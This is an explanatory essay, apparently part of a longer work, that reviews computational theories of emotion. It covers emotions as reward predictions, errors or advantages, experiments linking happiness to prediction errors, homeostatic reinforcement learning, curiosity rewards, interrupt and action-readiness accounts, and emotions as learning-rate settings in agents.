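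Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv replace errors with advantages. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would usually do there. If an agent's usual choice of restaurant is worth 4 and today's choice is worth 6, the advantage is +2. They propose that a running average of advantages could speed up learning, because it lets an agent keep changing its behaviour in a direction that has been working. Since advantages depend on the alternatives, this version can also explain why news of a missed opportunity spoils a mood even when it does not change what the person received.

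### A test with money and a slider

These proposals were mostly theoretical until researchers began to compare the quantities with people's reports. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices. Each was between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Of the equations the researchers compared, this one explained the ratings best once they had allowed for complexity:

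Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum covers every choice, j, up to the current one, t. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payout and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payout minus EV. The weights, w, differ from person to person. The forgetting factor, φ, lies between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

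The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end than at the start. According to the equation, this was because happiness depended on how recent results compared with expectations, not on the total. The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings.

Prediction errors had a larger weight (w₃) than expectations (w₂), so the same result should raise or lower happiness depending on the alternative. If a gamble pays either £2 or nothing with equal odds, and the result is nothing, EV is +1 and RPE is −1. The net effect on happiness is w₂ − w₃, which is negative. If the alternatives are losing £2 and losing nothing, a result of £0 gives an EV of −1 and an RPE of +1, and the net effect is positive. People did become less happy after getting £0 in the first case and happier in the second.

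In another version of the experiment, 21 people saw the results of only half their gambles. Choosing a promising gamble made them happier even when they never learned the result. Happiness therefore behaved partly like a value and partly like a prediction error, and the forgetting factor made it a running average of both.

The researchers repeated the task as a smartphone game with 18,420 unpaid players, who gave more than 200,000 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and errors outweighed expectations in all but one. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later mostly confirmed the original results in a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). Dopamine also appears to be involved. In *A link between age, affect, and predictions*, a drug that raised dopamine levels strengthened the effect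 of prediction errors on happiness.

In the original task linking happiness to reward prediction errors, a bigger prize also meant a bigger error, and there was nothing to learn. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had people learn how likely each option was to pay out, while the size of the prize varied independently. Happiness followed errors about the probability, not the amount. Someone who thought an option had a 30% chance of winning, and won, would be about equally pleased whether the prize was large or small. This strengthens the link between happiness and learning, but it means that happiness is not simply δ, which includes the size of the reward.

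The experiments are good evidence that one feeling depends on predictions, although they all involved small stakes over a short time and the equation left about half of the variation unexplained. They don't show that people are indifferent to the feeling itself. Testing that would require experiments on whether feelings drive choice.

### Why an agent would want a shortcut

An agent with unlimited time could work out the consequences of every possible plan. With five options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about 9.8 million sequences. A learned value replaces that search with a single stored number. An emotion that works this way would be a heuristic, a quick but fallible substitute for a calculation.

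In *Using Emotions to Enhance Decision-Making*, Antos and Pfeffer (2011) built agents on this principle, although the agents' emotions are neither values nor errors. Each agent has several goals, each with a fixed importance, v, a priority, p, between 1 and 10, and a degree of achievement, d, which is the agent's current estimate of its chance of eventually reaching the goal. The agent looks only one step ahead and picks the action that maximises the sum of d × v × p/10 over all its goals.

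Emotions change the priorities of the agent's goals. If d for some goal drops by more than a set threshold, the agent "fears" for that goal and raises its priority. Hope is the corresponding reaction to a rise in d. When payoffs have barely changed for ten rounds, boredom shuffles the priorities at random so that the agent tries something else. Antos and Pfeffer also defined anger and sadness, but left them out of the tests.

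For example, a robot might have two goals, staying safe and charging its battery, each with importance 1 and priority 5. Driving on to the charger would raise d for charging by 0.4, and retreating would raise d for safety by 0.3. The robot drives on, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 is more than 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If something then threatens it and fear raises the priority of safety to 8, the same retreat is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the robot backs off without calculating how the whole encounter would unfold. Its shifting priorities stand in for a long-run utility function that may be too complicated to write down.

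The first test was a gambling problem called a restless bandit. An agent faces five slot machines, each of which can be in a good, medium or bad state. The states keep changing, including those of machines that nobody is playing, and the agent knows neither the payoffs nor the rules of change. These were the average payoffs per round:

| Agent | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,500 rounds |
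|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-based | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Learns average payoffs | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| Switches after a sharp fall | 1.29 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Random | 1.91 | 3.03 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Best waiting rule, found by trying them all | 5.64 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 4.16 |

The last row is not a fair comparison, because no agent could know in advance how long to avoid each machine after a bad result. Antos and Pfeffer describe their emotion-based agent as coming close to it, but the agent earned only 65% to 76% as much. It clearly beat the simple alternatives on average, though one of the six threshold settings they tried did slightly worse than random choice over 1,500 rounds.

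In the second test, an agent searched for food on a 10 × 10 grid with eight friends and eight enemies, which all looked identical. It lost 100 points for meeting an enemy and gained 100 for meeting a friend. After an injury, fear made the agent avoid all creatures, and after a pleasant encounter, hope made it less cautious. This probably worked because enemies gathered in particular areas depending on the season, so one bad encounter made another more likely. The emotion-based agent beat several scripted strategies and came very close to a planner that solved a simplified version of the problem, with 144 states instead of over 8 million. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that their simulations provide little evidence about problems that existing algorithms can solve.

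In this design, a prediction can change what an agent is currently trying to do without changing its ultimate objective. A falling estimate triggers fear, which temporarily changes how much weight the agent gives each goal. But the agent treats its priorities as fixed when it chooses an action, so it never acts to avoid becoming afraid.

In people, however, an emotion that serves as a shortcut may also become something to avoid in its own right. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* also describes emotions as limiting which situations and actions a person considers, and gives the example of Ada, who feels ashamed after an argument. She stops planning her evening's television and considers a drink, some other way of calming herself, or going home to talk the argument through. Narrowing her options this way saves computation, but Ada's new goal is to reduce the bad feeling itself.

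### Emotions as heuristics of value

Some philosophers reached a similar idea by asking whether emotions can justify beliefs about what is good or bad. *No Need to Get Emotional* defends the view that emotions are heuristics of value. A heuristic answers a hard question by substituting an easier one. For instance, many people judge the risk of flying by how easily they can remember a plane crash. Similarly, someone wondering whether they have done wrong may check whether they feel guilty, because that is easier than weighing every consideration.

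The paper draws on research into how people judge risks. People want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, such as those associated with cancer, than of accidents. They underestimate slow dangers such as smoking, which cause little immediate feeling. They also rely more on emotion when they are short of time, as one would expect if emotion is a shortcut. On this view, then, emotions are useful but not conclusive evidence about value. Fear of a spider is a reason to think the spider is dangerous, but an expert's assurance that it is harmless can outweigh the fear.

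The philosopher Michael Brady objects that treating fear as evidence of danger counts the same evidence twice. If a bull's horns and rapid approach frighten me, and they are also my reasons for judging it dangerous, my fear adds no further evidence. The objection is right when the fear and the judgment rest on exactly the same information. But fear may also reflect past experiences that a person can't recall, or details they haven't consciously noticed, and then it does add evidence.

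This theory is broader than the reinforcement learning view that emotions are predictions. Guilt is supposed to indicate that an action was wrong, whether or not the person will be worse off for it. It would count as an estimate of future reward only if acting rightly were part of the person's objective. According to the paper, evolution also largely fixed our basic emotional tendencies, so these heuristics need not be learned.

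### Can one number tell fear from sadness?

A single negative number cannot distinguish anger from sadness over a lost month's work, or fear from sadness when both have the value −5. Defenders of the predictive reading have several answers, all of which add information to the number.

Broekens distinguishes emotions by timing, with fear as an error that a person imagines and distress as one that has occurred. Timing separates fear from sadness, but not sadness from anger, since both can follow an actual loss.

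In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls also distinguishes emotions by which reward or punishment is involved, how intense it is, whether it has been given or withheld, and whether the person can do anything about the situation. When an expected reward fails to arrive, someone who can act may become angry, while someone who can't is more likely to be sad.

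*A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* tries to distinguish emotions by how reward and predicted reward change over time. A simulated agent that needs energy to survive records its rewards and its predictions of future reward. A neural network then compresses short stretches of this record and groups similar ones without using labels, and the researchers match the groups to known emotions. For example, an agent about to be attacked might have normal reward but a sharp drop in predicted reward, which resembles fear. During a long famine, both might stay low, which resembles sadness.

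The most systematic answer gives each emotion its own calculation. Eldar (2022), in *The computational varieties of emotion*, described earlier computational accounts as inconsistent with one another and limited in scope. Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as Computations*, propose instead that emotions carry out three classes of computation, which evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects:

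| What is evaluated | Purpose | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| States | Evaluating outcomes | Pleasure and pain |
| States | Learning to predict outcomes | Happiness and sadness |
| Actions | Guiding one's own actions | Contentment and frustration |
| Actions | Guiding other people's actions | Gratitude and anger |
| Uncertain prospects | Planning to bring an outcome about | Desire and hope |
| Uncertain prospects | Planning to avoid an outcome | Fear and anxiety |

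When the person in the earlier example loses a month's work, their emotion depends on the cause. If a disk failed, they learn that things are worse than they had thought, and they are sad. If they blame themselves for not making a copy, they are frustrated. If a colleague stole the work, they are angry, and showing their anger may discourage the colleague from stealing again. The loss is the same size in each case, but the person needs to revise a different estimate.

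These answers largely meet the objection, and they are not ad hoc, because a learning agent needs to keep track of states, actions and prospects anyway. However, they make the predictive reading more modest, because a prediction can explain why an emotion feels good or bad, but whether it is fear or anger depends on what the prediction is about. This is close to what appraisal theorists have long held. Pleasure and pain, in the first row of the table, are also not predictions. They evaluate outcomes as they arrive, as the reward does in reinforcement learning.

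## How could an emotion be a built-in part of the objective?

A child's first burn hurts even though she has not yet learned that burns are bad. Pain therefore looks like a negative reward rather than an estimate of one. Hunger also looks like a negative reward, and the pleasure of a sweet taste looks like a positive one. These states are the clearest candidates for built-in parts of the objective, but theorists disagree about whether they are emotions.

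### Pain, hunger and fear

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* treats sensations such as pain as a separate type of affect from emotion. One reason to separate them is that people can justify their emotions. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on emotion (2018) explains, an angry person can cite an opponent's insulting tone, but nobody can justify a pain in the lower back. Neuroscientists have a different reason for not counting hunger and thirst as emotions. According to *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory*, researchers have mapped the basic emotions by stimulating the brain electrically but have never mapped hunger or thirst that way.

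Craig (2003), in *A new view of pain as a homeostatic emotion*, takes the opposite view, that pain belongs with hunger, thirst and itch as a feeling about the condition of the body. On this view, pain warns of damage that the body cannot repair by internal adjustments alone, so the animal has to act.

If pain and hunger are not emotions, supporting the component reading requires a less disputed example, such as fear. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) reviews experiments that come close to providing one. Electrical stimulation of certain circuits deep in the brain makes rats, cats and monkeys behave as if they were afraid. Animals also learn to escape or avoid this stimulation even though there is no predator or injury, so the state itself seems to be punishing.

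This is good evidence that fear itself can be something an animal tries to minimize. But the current might instead create a false estimate of danger, which an animal would also avoid. Such an estimate should normally fade after repeated trials without harm, but the electrode could renew it with each stimulation.

*Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* discusses the philosopher Colin Klein's account, which separates pain from painfulness. In his view, pain is a command to protect part of the body, such as "don't put weight on that ankle". Painfulness is a second command, about the pain, and only this one has to be unpleasant. If Klein is right, painfulness is a better candidate than pain for a built-in penalty in the objective, though critics dispute his account of painfulness.

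### Reward as a fall in need

Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive it from the needs of the body. They define drive, D, as the distance between the body's state, h, and its set point, h\*. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With a single need, the simplest version is:

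D(h) = |h\* − h|

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose energy has a set point of 100 and a meal supplies 20.

| Energy before | Drive before | Energy after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | +20 |
| 90 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 20 | −20 |

The same food is rewarding, neutral or punishing depending on need. But this version gives a meal the same reward at 80 as at 60, whereas rats will work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula, which also covers several needs at once:

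D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), with n > m > 1

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deviation. The reward for the meal is then 40² − 20² = 1,200 at an energy of 60, but only 400 at 80. If the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the reward drops to about 613, so severe thirst makes food less attractive. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between real needs, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. The formula also makes the animal cautious, because a certain deviation of 10 produces a drive of 100, while an even chance of 20 or 0 produces an average drive of 200.

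Their main mathematical result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. To see why, return to the simple version and compare two ways of getting from 60 to 100 in two steps, with the discount factor γ at 0.9:

| | Drive | Rewards | Total discounted reward | Total discounted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats steadily | 40 → 20 → 0 | +20, +20 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 20 |
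| Goes hungrier first | 40 → 60 → 0 | −20, +60 | −20 + 54 = 34 | 60 |

In both cases, the total reward equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the total drive: 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 38, and 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 34. The starting drive is fixed, so maximizing the total reward minimizes the total drive. Without discounting, both routes would give a total reward of 40, even if one brought the animal close to starvation. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount future rewards.

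The proof compares only routes that end at the set point. It also assumes that the set point never moves, that the agent knows its internal state exactly, and that its estimates of how food will affect it are right on average. Because the proof defines reward as a fall in drive, it shows that seeking such rewards and staying healthy are the same task. Whether brains compute reward this way is an empirical question. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, also note a connection with reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress towards a goal.

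An agent of this kind still has to learn predictions. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in a simulated agent whose only built-in aim was a stable temperature.

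The reward can also depend on a prediction. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent it straight to the stomach, although both reduced their need for water. Keramati and Gutkin propose that because digestion is too slow to wait for, the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell, and the reward is the *expected* fall in drive. This would explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

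They explain overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 5, the meal that gave no reward at an energy of 90 now gives a reward of 5, so the agent eats past the set point. The bonus is a clear case of pleasure as a component of the objective, since the agent pursues it even when doing so disrupts its own stability.

### Rewards and punishers in the genes

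Rolls thinks that the taste of food, rather than a fall in hunger, normally rewards an animal for eating, and that hunger sets how rewarding the taste is. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he points out that a drop of food on the tongue is a powerful reward, while putting food directly into the stomach or quietening the neurons that signal hunger is a weak one. If he is right, hunger is not itself a penalty that the animal is trying to remove.

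In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, as in Rolls's, food that reaches the stomach without being tasted or smelled gives almost no reward. Keramati and Gutkin think a taste is rewarding because it serves as an estimate of how much the food will reduce a need, whereas Rolls thinks genes make some tastes rewarding in themselves. Both accounts leave room for learning, and the state of the body can at least teach an animal which tastes to seek. Rolls describes how animals that lack a nutrient come to prefer a food that contains it, because they feel better some time after eating it. Yoshida and colleagues cite a study in which mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated them.

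Rolls argues more broadly that genes influence behaviour mainly by specifying goals. Genes could specify actions instead, as they do when a chick pecks at anything that looks like grain, but each response would need its own instructions and would be useless when circumstances changed. If genes make a sweet taste rewarding, the animal can learn any action that obtains it, from climbing a tree to buying food in a shop. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 of these primary rewards and punishers, including pain, sweet and salty tastes, and pleasant touch. He defines emotions as the states they elicit.

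In this theory, learned stimuli can also become rewards or punishers. *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?* (Rolls, 2018) describes two stages of learning. The animal first learns, sometimes in a single trial, that a stimulus such as the sight of a fruit goes with a primary reward such as its taste. It then learns, usually more slowly, which action will get the fruit. After the first stage, the sight of the fruit itself produces an emotional state, which Rolls describes as a signal of expected value.

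His theory therefore covers both readings. The distress of a burn corresponds to r because it is a response to a primary punisher, while fear at the sound of an approaching bus corresponds to V because it is a response to a learned one. Rolls also separates motivation from emotion by timing. If there is an even chance of getting fruit juice worth 1, the motivational state beforehand has a value of 0.5, and the emotional state afterwards has a value of 1 or 0. Rolls can still count fear of the bus as an emotion, even though it comes before any injury, because the learned punisher, the sound, has already arrived.

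Rolls's theory is less clear about whether animals pursue the emotion or the thing that elicits it. He writes that normally "we want because we like", but he also holds that the same genes make a sweet taste both wanted and liked. An animal built that way could work for sweetness without working for the pleasure. If the emotion is strictly a component of the objective, the pleasure itself would have to be the goal.

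### Curiosity and social approval

Curiosity has no obvious set point, but Rolls counts novelty among the primary rewards. Animals that find new things somewhat attractive will explore, and may discover places where they do better. This agrees with the older experiments in which hungry rats explored before they ate.

Engineers can build curiosity into an agent's reward directly. A standard method is to have the agent predict its next observation, and to pay it according to how wrong it was:

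r_curiosity = η × (o′ − ô′)²

Here o′ is what the agent observes, ô′ is what it predicted, and η sets how much curiosity counts relative to other rewards. For an image, the squared error is averaged over the pixels. The agent gets a reward for seeing a new corridor until it can predict what the corridor looks like, and then it moves on.

The best-known failure of this method involves a television showing static. If each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, the best possible guess is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The television keeps producing reward after the corridor's reward has fallen to zero, so the agent may stop exploring and stay in front of the screen. One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its errors rather than for the errors themselves, since there is nothing to learn from static.

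Curiosity of this sort is both a prediction error and part of the objective. The agent seeks out errors in its predictions of what it will see, not of how much reward it will get, and it seeks them for their own sake. The robot that signalled its Insight to human teachers also computed an error signal but received no reward for it, so the same kind of quantity can be a goal in one design and a by-product in another.

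It is harder to tell whether the value of social approval is built in. Rolls doubts that genes could specify every kind of social reward, and suggests that they specify a few general ones, such as acceptance by a group, approval, greetings and friendly faces. People would learn the rest. A student, for example, might learn to value a particular grade because it brings praise. But Rolls concedes that some items on his list of primary rewards may be learned too. Carers smile at a baby while feeding and comforting it, so smiles could start out neutral and become valuable by association. If approval stayed rewarding long after it had stopped leading to anything else, that would be better evidence that its value is partly built in.

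When Keramati and Gutkin published their theory, they said that it did not yet cover social rewards or novelty, because it needs a regulated quantity and a set point. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a 2025 study of circuits in the hypothalamus, which suggests that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates hunger and thirst. Loneliness would then resemble hunger, and too much company, such as a long party, could take someone past their set point. They also mention a proposal that people's financial targets work like set points. That would fit someone who relaxes after reaching a savings goal, but not a miser who keeps saving, because the miser's set point would have to keep moving.

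### Does need have to be felt?

A thermostat corrects deviations from a set point, but few people think that the temperature matters to it. Some neuroscientists argue that such deviations matter to an animal because it feels them. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) describe how the brain continuously maps the state of the body. When blood sugar falls, the change in the map triggers corrections, such as salivation and a search for food, which stop once balance returns. In Damasio's view, feelings are the mental experience of such bodily states.

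*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) explains what this experience might be for. Breathing is usually automatic, but in a burning building the automatic response fails because the air no longer contains what the body expects. An animal without feelings can then only act more or less at random, and will usually die. One that feels itself suffocating can tell whether each move is making things better or worse, and change course in time.

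They add that the feelings must differ in kind. If an animal scores 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation, it can't add these into a total need of 16 out of 20, because escaping the heat would lower the total without supplying oxygen. The animal must also attend to the most pressing need first. A lecturer with a full bladder may not notice it until the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute.

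Solms and colleagues are building an artificial agent on these principles, and their group described an early version in 2025. The agent has three needs and lives in a simple virtual world. It has no direct access to its simulated body or surroundings, so it must infer from limited signals which need is most urgent and what will satisfy it. The researchers suggest that the agent's affect would be its changing confidence that it is succeeding in staying alive. On that account, the needs are part of the objective, but the feeling is closer to an estimate of how well the agent is meeting them.

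At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness, invited experts held a straw poll on the most convincing test for feelings, and chose one based on drugs. Zebrafish return to places where researchers have given them drugs such as cocaine, which meet no nutritional need, and many scientists infer that the fish like the feeling. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly if signals that used to accompany a needed resource appeared without it, but they have not yet reported such a result.

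They anticipate the objection that such behaviour would show only that someone had hijacked the agent's reward signal. They answer that human addiction also fits that description, and that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. They concede that an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could pass the test.

A more serious objection is that the control function doesn't seem to require feeling. Rolls notes that a punisher only has to make the responses that precede it less likely, and need not feel like anything. The body also meets some needs unconsciously. *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* points out that the processes behind hunger and thirst also reduce energy use and water loss, and that people are never aware of those adjustments.

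Solms and colleagues could accept these examples, since they think feeling is necessary only when automatic responses fail and the animal has to choose. But agents with homeostatic rewards can learn flexible behaviour too. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies to find food, with no separate reward for movement, and report that the method also works in a physical robot. Another group gave each need its own learning module and let the modules compete to determine the next action. This kept the needs distinct, as Solms and colleagues recommend, and improved performance in complex environments. None of these designs required assuming that the agent felt anything. The argument from control is a good reason to build an agent that monitors several needs separately, but showing that the agent feels this monitoring would take a further argument.

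The drug test also bears on whether feelings are goals. If zebrafish return because they like how cocaine feels, pleasure is part of their objective, and learning that cocaine contains no food would not stop them from returning. The agent that Solms and colleagues describe would instead return because it wrongly infers that the place will meet a need. They expect it to stop making this mistake once its unmet needs grow large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

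## Could an emotion be neither?

An agent has rewards, which score what happens to it, and values, which estimate what will happen. It also needs ways to switch tasks, set how fast it learns and decide how often to try something new. Several theorists have placed emotions among these controls. On their accounts, an emotion changes how an agent works without being one of its goals or predictions.

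### Emotions as interrupts

The oldest of these accounts began as a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer models of thinking had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, assumed that people, too, can attend to only a few things at once. They can still serve many needs by queuing them, for example by finishing a letter before having lunch, but this fails when a need can't wait.

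Simon's solution was an interrupt mechanism, which monitors for urgent events while the person does other things and can stop whatever else is going on. The trigger may be a sudden noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a memory that causes anxiety. The interruption can start a long sequence of learned actions, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and drops what he is doing to respond. In this theory the emotion is the interruption, and the racing heart and the feeling of fear follow from it.

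Learning usually makes interruptions rarer. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can do both at once and shows less emotion. Broekens also expects fear to fade with learning, but for a different reason: the person's estimates already include the danger. Simon says learning can also have the opposite effect, since someone who fails to deal with an emergency and gets hurt may react more hastily the next time. He concedes that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music, since nothing urgent has interrupted them.

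### Action readiness

Simon's theory explains why a person stops what they are doing, but it explains less about how emotions differ from one another. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed the idea by linking different emotions to different courses of action. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda made preparation for action, or action readiness, the defining feature of emotion. Action readiness is more flexible than a reflex and faster than a plan, because it prepares a person for a type of action, such as attacking or withdrawing, but leaves the exact movements open.

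In *Functions of anger in the emotion system*, Roseman (2018) quotes someone who was thrown out as a child with nowhere to go: "I feel like breaking things, hurting things, yelling, and screaming." On Frijda's account, these urges all express a single readiness to attack, and the person may act on none of them.

Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, built a crude version of this into simulated animals that searched for food and water. Whenever one animal touched another, its "anger" signal rose, which made that animal more likely to fight. The signal was neither a reward nor an estimate of one. With the best settings, more of the angry animals survived, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.09). This is weak evidence, especially because the result comes from the best of many combinations of settings.

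One objection to Frijda is that any agent that has learned to turn left at a junction is ready to turn left there, and nobody would call that readiness an emotion. Frijda answered that emotional readiness takes precedence over whatever else the person is doing. This makes his theory quite similar to Simon's.

### Emotions as coordinating programs

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) say that the mind contains many specialised programs, which would interfere with one another if they all ran at once. For example, someone who has just seen a lion should not fall asleep, however tired they are. Cosmides and Tooby think an emotion is a higher-level program that switches the others on or off and adjusts their settings to suit a situation that people's ancestors met repeatedly.

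Cosmides and Tooby's main example is a person alone at night, possibly being followed. Creaks and rustles become easier to hear, and the person needs less evidence before treating them as footsteps. Hunger and pain fade, and safety becomes the first priority. A hallway closet or the branches of a tree suddenly look like hiding places. Blood leaves the digestive system, and the person gets ready to hide, run, fight or freeze. Cosmides and Tooby say fear is all of these changes together, rather than any one of them. They think a person can be in this state without feeling afraid.

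Some of the changes affect what the person wants. In vindictive anger, for example, injuring the offender becomes a goal. The anger creates this goal, much as fear raised the priority of safety in Antos and Pfeffer's agents, but the anger is not itself the goal.

Much of the theory consists of predictions about how a well-designed mind should work. When the chapter appeared, Cosmides and Tooby were still testing several of them, including the prediction that fear changes how people reason about precautions.

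### What sets off the alarm?

Defenders of the predictive reading can reply that an interrupt or a coordinating program has to start at the right moment. An agent must evaluate its situation to know when that is, so perhaps the emotion is a prediction after all.

Cosmides and Tooby's own example supports this. Suppose a shortcut under a tree saves 1 unit of effort, and a predator hiding in the tree would do harm equal to 1,000 units. Even if the tree is 98% likely to be safe, the shortcut's expected value is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02, so a well-designed animal should act as if the predator were there. That expected value is an estimate of future reward, even if evolution built in part of the calculation.

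But a low value is not enough to trigger an interrupt. Suppose one person will have to pay a fine of 10 next month, and another is about to drop a vase worth 10. If the discount factor is close to 1, the two losses have almost the same value, but only the person with the vase needs to stop what they are doing. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* makes the similar point that whether a threat interrupts depends on how important and urgent it is. An interruption can also come before any estimate of harm. A loud bang stops a conversation before anyone knows what it means, although Broekens would call this startle, not an emotion.

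The reply therefore shows that predictions often cause interrupts, but not that interrupts are predictions. A textbook reinforcement learning agent compares its options afresh at every step, so it can change course without an interrupt. An agent that commits to a ten-step plan may accurately estimate the danger from an approaching car and still not use that estimate until step ten. To react in time, it needs both the estimate and an interrupt, and which of the two we should call "fear" is partly a question of words.

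### Emotions as settings for learning

Engineers often tune a learning agent by hand, setting how fast it learns and how far ahead it looks. Animals have nobody to do this for them. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, proposed that the brain tunes itself with four chemicals that act across large parts of it, and suggested treating emotion as this tuning system. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya published the fuller version in 2002:

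| Chemical | Quantity in the algorithm | Effect of a higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | Raises the estimate of what led to the outcome |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Delayed rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | The agent picks the best-looking option more consistently |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New experience changes estimates faster |

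Dopamine's role fits the predictive reading, but the other three chemicals control how the agent learns and chooses. For instance, an agent may choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). If two options are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the worse one 12% of the time when β is 2 and 38% of the time when β is 0.5. A surprise that lowered β would immediately make the agent explore more, without changing any reward or value.

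The discount factor, γ, is a less clear case. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 4 now or 10 after five steps. With γ at 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 5.9 now, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.8, it is worth 3.3, so the agent takes the 4. If the objective is the total discounted reward, changing γ changes the objective.

The evidence for Doya's one-to-one mapping is mixed, and the general idea that brains adjust their own learning is easier to defend than any particular pairing. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes experiments in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and others in which activating such neurons made animals more willing to work for delayed rewards. But the same neurons also seem to help animals switch when the better option changes, and in a 2021 model serotonin helps set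 the learning rate. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) had already suggested that serotonin signals the long-run average reward, which is closer to a prediction.

### A surprise signal in one algorithm

The growling dog example can show the effect of a changing learning rate. Suppose the dog used to bite every passer-by, giving a reward of −10, but now wears a muzzle that two agents haven't noticed. Both give the growl a value of −10, and roadworks force them to walk past three times. They update this value by the same rule as before, but with different learning rates.

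One agent's α is always 0.1. The other has an alarm signal that raises α from 0.1 to 0.5 whenever the prediction error is above 2 or below −2.

| Safe passages | Value with a steady α | Value with the alarm signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −9 | −5 |
| 2 | −8.1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −7.29 | −1.25 |

When the roadworks end, the agents can choose again. If the short route saves time worth 3, the steady agent expects 3 − 7.29 = −4.29 and goes the long way, while the other expects 3 − 1.25 = +1.75 and takes the short route. Both have had the same experiences and rewards, and both are estimating the same quantity. The signal changes how fast the estimate moves, but it is not a term in the reward or the value, so the agent gains nothing by being surprised.

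Such a signal can also do harm. If the dog bites one passer-by in five, the correct value is −2. When both agents start with that estimate, a single bite produces an error of −8. The steady agent's estimate falls to −2.8, so the short route is still worth taking. The alarm signal lowers the other agent's estimate to −6, so that agent avoids the street after one unlucky bite.

Tiwari (2025) tested a larger agent of this kind in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*. Its "stress" is a running average of disappointments (negative prediction errors) and can raise the learning rate up to sixfold. Its "curiosity" measures how badly the agent predicts what it will observe next. When curiosity is low, training encourages more varied actions, but the agent earns no bonus for it. Its "confidence" makes updates smaller when value estimates are stable.

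In one test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, gravity roughly tripled and the pole became twice as heavy. The agent regained 90% of its performance within 50 attempts, while a standard agent never recovered. But the standard agent was easy to beat because its learning rate had fallen to about a thirtieth of its starting value. A version of the agent without the stress signal, which raises the learning rate, also failed. This suggests that the higher rate helped. But stress stayed high after the recovery, which kept the learning rate near its maximum. Tiwari reports no comparison with an agent whose learning rate was high throughout, so it is unclear whether a signal that responds to surprises adds any benefit.

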